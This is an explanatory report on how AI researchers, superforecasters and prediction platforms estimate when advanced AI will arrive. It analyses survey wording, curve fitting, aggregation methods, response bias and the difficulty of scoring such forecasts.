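# How experts and forecasters justify estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, and how good their evidence is

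## What a timeline forecast is, and why it is hard to check

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, usually the ability to do most or all of the work that people now do. AI researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and bloggers publish timelines, and their dates are decades apart. In the latest round of a survey series that began in 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The same survey gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. As of February 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, gave "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) an even chance of arriving by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from a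 careers-advice charity. These forecasts concern different events, and nobody can yet check any of them against an outcome.

### What a full forecast contains

A complete forecast names an event, defines it precisely enough that people can later agree on whether it happened, and gives a probability for each date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a good example from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts forecast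 when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The headline year, 2050, therefore rests on a supposition. Multiplying through by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so that the even chance falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is approximate: the figures are medians of separate answers, and the expert in the middle on one need not be in the middle on another.)

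A single year also hides how uncertain a forecast is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier round of the same researcher survey. Respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2027, only four years after the survey, and a 50% chance by 2047. The gap was wider in the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), where the 10% date for the automation of all labour was 20 years away and the 50% date was 122 years away.

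The survey's published year is also calculated from many people's answers rather than given by any one respondent. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crosses 50%. Individual curves vary so widely that, in the *2022 AI expert survey results*, almost any pairing of a date with a probability roughly matched someone's view. Because a gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, the method can represent a person who thinks the event will never happen only as one who expects it extremely late. LEAP's two-step question allows for "never".

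### The milestones

Grace and colleagues use two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, working without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines that do every job better than the humans now employed in it, and for less money. Both definitions leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

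Other surveys define HLMI differently. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the letters for *human*-level machine intelligence and set a lower bar. It required machines to collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

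AGI has no agreed definition. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which concerns robotics. 80,000 Hours considers these conditions both too strict, because they include robotics, which lags behind, and too lax, because a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), used an even looser definition.

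| Milestone | What machines must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, above the 90th-percentile professional, within a cost limit | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |
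| AGI (Astral Codex Ten) | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AGI (Metaculus, via 80,000 Hours) | Four conditions, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| AGI (Cybernews, via Playtech) | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person or above | 22.3% of respondents say it exists already |

The 69 years between HLMI and FAOL in this table are odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then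 name an occupation likely to be among the last automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers revised, makes that last mistake by describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

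The survey team asked some participants about HLMI and others about FAOL, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so no researcher gave two conflicting dates. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Many of those who gave a date in the 2040s would probably have given a far later one if asked the other question. So it matters a good deal which answer is quoted, and a reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people report the HLMI figures far more often than the FAOL ones.

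One person can also give dates decades apart for different stages of AI's arrival without contradiction. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after adoption. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten gives an even chance of AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and an even chance that AI *does* half of them less than ten years after reaching that point. Adding these estimates puts the second milestone in the mid-2040s.

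Some researchers object that there is no threshold to forecast. Present systems are expert at some things and poor at others, and if that unevenness lasts, there is no single scale on which a system could reach "general" intelligence. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition of AGI covering all tasks is coherent even if progress is uneven. They concede that a system that outperforms humans in 80% of domains might be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

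### Getting a judgement out of someone

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person's judgement in a usable form, usually as probabilities or dates. AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher surveys, uses two forms of question. Under the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that a milestone will come within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both framings should produce the same probability curve, but in 2023 the even-chance date for HLMI was 34 years away under fixed years and 17 years away under fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they average the two with equal weight. A survey that used only one framing could have reported a headline estimate that differed by years, even if the researchers' views were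 the same.

Many procedures also ask for a rationale, the written reasons for an estimate. The rationale in *My AI Opinions* starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That length has been growing exponentially, and the author extrapolates the trend to reach human level near the early end of his range. He then allows for earlier dates, in case AI speeds up AI research, and for later ones, in case a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress. The rationale lets a reader check the measurements and argue with the adjustments, which a bare "2034" would not.

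### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

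Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If events of some kind happen a fraction *q* of the time and a forecaster always says *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 80%, saying 80% gives an average score of 0.16, while saying 100% gives 0.20 and saying 50% gives 0.25. But an 80% forecast that scores 0.64 may have been bad or just unlucky, and only a long run of cases can distinguish bad forecasting from bad luck.

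Superforecasters are people researchers have identified by such runs, mostly on questions about geopolitics and economics. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen and which would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, which is a large advantage but one measured over less than a year.

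### Why AGI forecasts have no score

By most definitions AGI has not arrived, and since it would arrive only once, each forecaster would even then have only one result to be judged on. Some parts of a timeline can be checked earlier. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, the forecast that gave it a 10% chance by then will have a squared error of 0.01, while a sceptic's forecast of 1% would have a squared error of 0.0001. This difference is trivial, and it would stay small for years even between people whose even-chance dates are half a century apart, because they agree that HLMI is unlikely to arrive in the early years.

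People may also disagree about whether the event has happened, as the Cybernews respondents already do. LEAP lets a majority of its panel decide, which makes the question answerable but turns a forecast about AI into a forecast about what panelists will say. In an earlier wave, experts predicted on average that 23% of panelists would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best match for the state of AI in 2030. This is different from giving the scenario a 23% probability, since a person could expect 23% of a panel to choose it and still think it almost certainly false. The institute first reported the figure as the scenario's probability, then corrected its wording after criticism, as a commenter noted under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

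Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip makers adopted it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If short AI timelines draw in money and talent and later prove correct, foresight would not be the only reason.

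Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. They can score the same people on nearer-term questions, such as how long a task AI systems will manage by the end of the year. They can examine rationales for false premises and missing steps. They can also test a procedure, such as a way of asking questions or running a group discussion, in fields where answers arrive quickly. All of these checks depend on skill or soundness in one setting carrying over to another. Sarma and colleagues and 80,000 Hours both doubt that accuracy on short, well-specified questions guarantees accuracy on an unprecedented event decades away. Some evidence from AI forecasting systems supports this doubt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, these systems now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested earlier systems on conditional questions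 (how likely one thing is if another happens), those systems did markedly worse.

### Rough methods as a benchmark

A score means little without something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a rough method, meaning a simple rule, trend line or base rate (how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases) that someone applies with little judgement about the particular case.

Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A rule that gives each event a 70% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An expert sorts the same events into seven that she thinks likely and three that she thinks unlikely. Six of the seven happen, and so does one of the three. If she gave the likely events 90% and the unlikely ones 20%, she scores 0.16 and beats the rule. If she gave them 100% and 0%, she scores 0.20 and loses most of her advantage. To improve on a simple rule, a forecaster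 needs knowledge that the rule doesn't use, and probabilities that reflect how reliable that knowledge is. Good methods for eliciting forecasts might help with either.

Nobody can directly compare expert AGI forecasts with a rough method, because neither has been scored. Expert timelines also often include a rough method. *My AI Opinions*, for example, combines a trend line with adjustments for faster research, scarce computing power and the chance of being "fundamentally wrong about everything". The value of asking experts depends on whether such adjustments make a forecast more accurate than the trend line alone, and on which ways of asking for them make that more likely.

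## Surveys of AI researchers

Computer scientists have polled one another about human-level AI since at least 1972, mostly in small groups. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sought a broader sample in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people: participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The 170 who replied gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Müller and Bostrom defined as AI that can carry out most human professions, rather than every task. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

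The 2040 figure depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 answers and had a median of 2040 themselves. Müller and Bostrom describe them as committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence. Their response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors, whose median was 2050. The medians also exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% question.

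AI Impacts later reused Müller and Bostrom's term HLMI for a stricter milestone, and the two are easily confused. Sarma and colleagues, for example, pair Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI with the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, although that gap comes from AI Impacts' survey.

### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, each time under Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied.

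| Round | People invited | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | Response rate somewhat above that of 2023 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of authors from the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | Authors from six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
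| December 2024 | Authors from the same six venues | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the figures for the last come from Portfolio. For the 2022 round, Portfolio and the first announcement, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022), both give 2059 for HLMI. In the last round, AI Impacts found that it had invited some people by mistake, so it removed their replies and analysed the remaining 1,580 of 2,052.

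The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came 13 years closer in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years closer in the 14 months after that. The change between 2022 and 2023 is too large to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues found a *p*-value of 0.0001 among respondents who answered the same form of the question. The wider choice of venues does not seem to explain the change either, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers much like everyone else's. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier.

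Forecasts for particular tasks moved far less. The survey also asks when AI will be able to do things such as fold laundry or build a payment-processing website, and 32 of these questions were the same in 2022 and 2023. On average their even-chance dates came forward by one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The contrast with 2016 is stranger. By 2023 researchers expected HLMI 14 years sooner than their predecessors had, yet they gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in both surveys. Part of this may be mechanical. AI Impacts keeps asking about old tasks even if AI can perhaps already do them, and respondents can only name dates in the future. But the comparison gives little support to the idea that researchers arrive at a date for HLMI by adding up their expectations for separate skills. (In 2023 they expected an AI-written bestseller about 20 years before a solution to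 a long-standing open problem in mathematics.)

### What the wording does to the answer

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to questions with fixed years or fixed probabilities, and to questions about HLMI or FAOL, so a large difference between the groups must come from the questions. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts sets out the raw answers from 2023, which show how large the differences are.

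| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing typically said in 20 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years typically said 30%, and they gave it a 50% chance only at 40 years. The gap between HLMI and full automation of labor (FAOL) was even larger. Researchers asked about fixed years typically gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years, compared with 30% for HLMI.

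The answer format may also affect whether people say "never". Müller and Bostrom's survey included a box for "never", and 16.5% of respondents ticked it when asked by what year HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing. AI Impacts' respondents had to type the word. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted each "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, so at most about one answer in 200 can have been "never". The two surveys reached different people a decade apart, but a visible box probably prompts some respondents to doubt that HLMI will ever arrive.

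Grace and colleagues treat these effects as evidence against their own results. They write that if a seemingly unimportant change to a question changes the answers a lot, then even the average answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. Trends between rounds are more reliable, because every round has used the same versions. In 2023, even the framing that produced later estimates gave 34 years until HLMI, down from 37 years for both framings combined in 2022.

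The choice of which question to report also affects what readers learn. In her 2022 announcement, Grace remarked that the headline "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. Adamczewski would pool the answers to the two questions into a single estimate, arguing that separate results let people quote the one they prefer. But respondents were never asked for a pooled date, and if they did understand "tasks" and "occupations" differently, it combines estimates for two different events.

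### From three answers to a curve

Fitting a curve to each person's three answers is what allows Grace and colleagues to combine the two framings. Their gamma curves have two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale, and for each respondent they choose the two that make

(*p*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *c*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *c*₃)²

as small as possible, where the *p*s are the probabilities in the person's three answers and the *c*s are the probabilities on the curve at the same dates.

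Suppose a respondent gives the median HLMI answers from the table: a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at the three dates. It also gives probabilities the respondent never stated, such as 24% within 10 years and 81% within 40. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers directly about 10 and 40 years, the median answers were 10% and 50%. The curve is fitted correctly, but it extends the framing effect from the dates in the respondent's answers to all other dates.

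The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that when the fit is poor, the curve tends to match two answers and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

The squared-error rule causes this, because it counts a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a modest change of mind, while going from 90% to 99.98% all but rules out a possibility that the person took seriously. Adamczewski prefers the logarithmic loss, which adds up

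−[*p* log *c* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *c*)]

over the three answers. Compared with a perfect fit, it penalises the second of those misses about 26 times as heavily as the first. For his main results he avoids the problem altogether with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Adamczewski found that replacing the gamma curves changes the group's date only slightly once he has combined everyone's answers, because the curves usually fit the middle answer well and the worst misses are at the ends. Those misses matter a good deal for anyone interested in a single respondent's view of the distant future.

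### From many curves to one date

The averaging method has a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median.

Suppose three people give an event a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of happening by some early year. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. For a later year they say 10%, 95% and 100%, so the mean is 68% and the median is 95%. The mean is above the median in the early year because one person gives a very high estimate, and below it in the later year because one person gives a very low one. The median doesn't depend on how extreme those two estimates are.

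The real answers follow the same pattern. Few respondents give FAOL much chance by 2040 or 2060, but some of those who do are very confident. By 2080 and 2100, the respondents' curves cluster near 0% or 100%, with few in between. By 2500, most curves are close to 100%, but a minority are still low enough to keep the mean well below the median.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
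|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These figures are Adamczewski's. When he reran the original method, he got a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110, whereas Grace and colleagues published 2116. His own analysis reaches an 80% chance in 2103, seven years earlier than the mean does for HLMI alone, even though his pool includes all the late FAOL answers. Most of this difference comes from using the median instead of the mean. The year 2843 comes from the sceptical minority, whose probability curves stay low for centuries.

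So the same answers can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski, who does not claim to have found the right one, has moderate confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement and "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose the median partly for convenience, because taking the median of the probabilities or of the years gives the same curve. The mean of the years is useless, as the 457,000-year answer above shows.

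Another method in the literature on combining forecasts is to convert probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean, which gives extreme views more weight than the ordinary mean does. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to about 1%. This method suits a group whose members have good grounds for their extreme numbers. It fails on this survey because in almost any year some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve pulls the result toward the same extreme.

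Adamczewski is more confident that any group date should be reported with the range of opinion. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of respondents gave automation by 2048 chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Grace and colleagues point out that when views are this far apart, few respondents can be close to the truth. An average of many inaccurate guesses can still be accurate if the errors cancel out, but they won't if the whole group leans in the same direction.

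### Reasons, and the time to think of them

The surveys collect many numerical estimates but few reasons for them. Müller and Bostrom asked one question about the grounds for respondents' views. Before giving dates, respondents picked the lines of research they thought would contribute most to HLMI, such as cognitive science, neural networks or faster hardware. The question was also meant to make them think about what HLMI would require. Their choices had no relevant correlation with their dates, so respondents who picked neural networks, for example, did not tend to forecast HLMI earlier.

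AI Impacts asks a random subset of its respondents open questions after some of the numerical ones. It also has people think aloud as they answer draft questions, to learn how they understand the wording. But the published timelines use only the numerical answers, and most respondents never write down why they chose 20 years over 60. Some of the panels described in the next section routinely ask for reasons.

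The survey comes closest to asking for a line of reasoning in its questions about past progress. Respondents say how long they have worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If an area has covered a third of the distance in 10 years, it would need another 20 at the same speed. Grace and colleagues did this calculation for each respondent in 2023 and got a median of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years they got by asking directly about HLMI, and far below the 93 years for FAOL.

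The similarity to the HLMI figure may mean that researchers extend the progress they have seen in a straight line, but it could also be a coincidence. The calculation covers a single area, while HLMI requires progress in all of them, including the slowest. It also assumes a constant speed, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

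Respondents have little time for anything more elaborate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to critics, Katja Grace estimates that the whole survey takes about 15 minutes. The 2023 respondents were asked about six to seven milestones each on average, and had to give three numbers for each milestone. If they had spent all 15 minutes on these, they would have had less than two and a half minutes per milestone, but they also had to answer questions about AI's risks and social effects.

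Some of the answers show signs of haste or confusion. Of the 2,752 people who answered milestone questions, 206 gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later date than by an earlier one at least once, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues discarded such answers. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines might arrive. The rest know the technology from their daily work, but most of them were probably forming a forecast on the spot.

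Critics have asked whether such guesses are worth collecting if they aren't based on a well-supported model. AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing, because any decision to hurry or restrain a technology already rests on somebody's guess about its effects. It argues that the views of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is deciding. Grace calls the experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and would treat them as rough estimates that need closer study. This is a fair defence of asking researchers, but it doesn't establish how much weight to give their estimate of 2047 against a trend line.

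### Who answers, and who is missing

About six in seven of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take its survey. If their views on timing differ from those of the researchers who did, the published dates do not represent the whole group.

Grace's first reply is that a 15% response rate is normal. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but rates fell as invitation lists grew, to around 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025, got 4%. These comparisons answer the charge of carelessness, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

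Her account of how AI Impacts tries to limit the bias is more relevant. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so people with strong opinions about AI risk have little reason to expect questions about it. In 2023 the team offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered the money to everyone. Payment brings in people who have no particular interest in the topic. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. In 2022 only 73% finished.

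Much of the FAQ is about the survey's figures on human extinction, which critics suspect are inflated by worried researchers. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given the social effects of advanced AI little or no thought, and their median estimate of the risk was the same, 5%. This suggests that worry didn't inflate the risk figures, but it is weaker evidence that the timing estimates are unbiased, because researchers who find the subject of human-level AI silly may delete the survey email.

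Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and as a group they expected HLMI earlier, so a sample that included them in proportion would give a somewhat earlier date. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much.

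Sarma and colleagues note that people who are optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to become AI researchers. That would make the field's estimates too early, even if every researcher surveyed responded.

The shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies probably has the opposite effect. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample underrepresents them because the companies publish less and less at the venues from which it takes names. Company researchers see unreleased systems and the results of internal tests. They may also be too hopeful about their own projects, or have a financial interest in short timelines, so including more of them would not necessarily make the average more accurate. But a survey that draws on published papers will pick up what company researchers know late or at second hand.

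The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The two previous intervals between rounds were only 14 months each, and the HLMI date moved by 13 years in one and by five in the other. The 2042 figure is therefore best read as what researchers thought in December 2024, before they had seen any of the systems released since.

The Cybernews poll, from early October 2026, is more recent but much weaker. Its sample is small and its definition of AGI is loose, so it cannot show how far the 2042 date would have moved. Playtech reports that 24.3% of respondents expected AGI within two years, in addition to those who thought it already existed. On a question about reasons, 52.4% thought that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be.

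## Tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys work alone, spend a few minutes on each milestone and are paid the same however accurate their answers are. Some tournaments, standing panels and forecasting websites instead pay for accuracy or have people argue in teams, and others let them revise their forecasts later. Organisers also have to decide how to judge whether AGI has arrived, and they have tried a list of tests, one philosopher's judgement and a panel vote.

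### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. A few of the questions were about AI timelines. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts, but the Forecasting Research Institute later reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general.

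Over the tournament's four stages, participants made individual forecasts and refined them in teams, and each team summarized its members' arguments. The institute gave prizes for rationales that helped other people forecast better. Accuracy was harder to reward, because some outcomes would not be known until 2100. For distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to look for it too. But the method gives forecasters no reason to report a belief they expect the others to reject.

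The main timeline question was when a single, publicly known AI system would meet four conditions. It would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind companies set in job interviews, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Another question was how likely Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Vincent Müller, was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

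| Group | Even chance of advanced AI | 90% range | People answering | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | People answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 32–34 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27–32 |
| All experts | 2046 | 2029–2097 | 23–24 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12–15 |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 9 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 |

Far fewer than 169 people answered these questions. The experts' date of 2046 comes from about two dozen people, only nine of whom specialised in AI. The 14-year gap between the two groups' medians is also small compared with each group's own uncertainty, and each median lies well inside the other group's range.

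The record so far also does not favour one date over the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 XPT questions that had come due by mid-2025. But Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

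The institute also surveyed participants after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, without teams or rewards for accuracy. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The same people had given advanced AI an even chance by 2060. Much of the difference may be due to the survey's stricter definition of AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly.

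Superforecasters and AI experts in the survey also gave inconsistent answers to two questions that defined an event the same way. One asked how likely "transformative AI" was by 2070, defined as any scenario in which world output in one year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The other asked how likely such a jump in output was by 2100, without mentioning AI. Superforecasters gave median answers of 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, while the 23 AI experts gave 15% and 5%. An event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, and if each person had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too. The label "transformative AI" apparently made the jump seem more likely, so a good forecasting record does not protect people from the wording effects that AI Impacts found among researchers.

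### Metaculus

Metaculus has two questions about AGI, which Hadshar calls weak and strong. The strong question has a robotics condition and resolves to the date when a system meets all four of its conditions. The XPT's conditions for "advanced AI" are stricter than the weak question's and include some, but not all, of the strong question's. On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. Its users would presumably have dated the XPT's "advanced AI" between those two years, at least six years earlier than the XPT's experts did and at least 20 years earlier than its superforecasters did.

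Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so the median changes with the news. The XPT's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and February 2026, the Metaculus date for strong AGI moved from 2040 to 2033, the figure that 80,000 Hours reports. The expected wait therefore fell by about ten years, from 17 to seven, in 40 months.

Metaculus users, however, are self-selected. Researchers can check who didn't answer a survey against the list of people invited, but Metaculus has no such list. People who expect AGI soon may be more inclined to forecast it. Some XPT participants argued that Metaculus forecasts lean towards optimism about AI progress.

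Forecasters chosen for their skill also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team of practised forecasters, gave a 31% chance that by 2030 an AI would pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable human with access to experts. Three months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The events differ, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but the gap is still very large for two groups of skilled forecasters.

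A list of tests lets outsiders check the result without asking anyone's opinion. But a system might pass the tests without having the ability that people care about, which is part of 80,000 Hours' complaint about the Metaculus list. A system could also have that ability and fail the XPT's list, for example if a company built it to do most office work but never trained it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

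### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, LEAP, began in June 2025 and asks the same people new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Only 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel only partly makes up for the shortage of company researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

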